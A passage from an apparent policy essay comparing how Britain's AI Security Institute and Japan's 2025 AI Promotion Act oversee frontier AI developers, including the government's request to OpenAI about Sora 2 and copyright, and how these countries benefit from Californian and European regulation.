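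But AISI can only report what it finds. No frontier statute lets the British government order changes to a model, however alarming the results. AISI's early access also depends on the companies and on the US government, which reportedly asked the companies in September to delay it. The British approach relies on developers to keep giving access and to fix what testers find, even when this delays a profitable release.

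Japan passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, mainly to promote AI research and use. Under the act, companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate harmful uses and offer guidance. It sets no fines for companies that ignore the guidance. Existing laws on crime, copyright and personal data deal with specific harms.

Japanese companies often follow informal guidance because they expect to deal with the same ministries for decades, but foreign developers have less reason to comply. In October 2025 the Japanese government asked OpenAI to stop its video generator, Sora 2, from infringing the copyright of Japanese anime and games. OpenAI had already promised copyright owners more control after complaints from several countries, so the case is weak evidence that Japanese guidance works on a foreign company. Stronger evidence would be a foreign developer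 withdrawing or changing a profitable model mainly because the Japanese government asked.

Britain and Japan also benefit from other governments' laws. People there can read a framework that a developer publishes to comply with California law, and a developer that improves a model to satisfy the European Commission will often sell the same model everywhere. A country therefore risks less by waiting while others regulate than it would if Washington and Brussels waited too.
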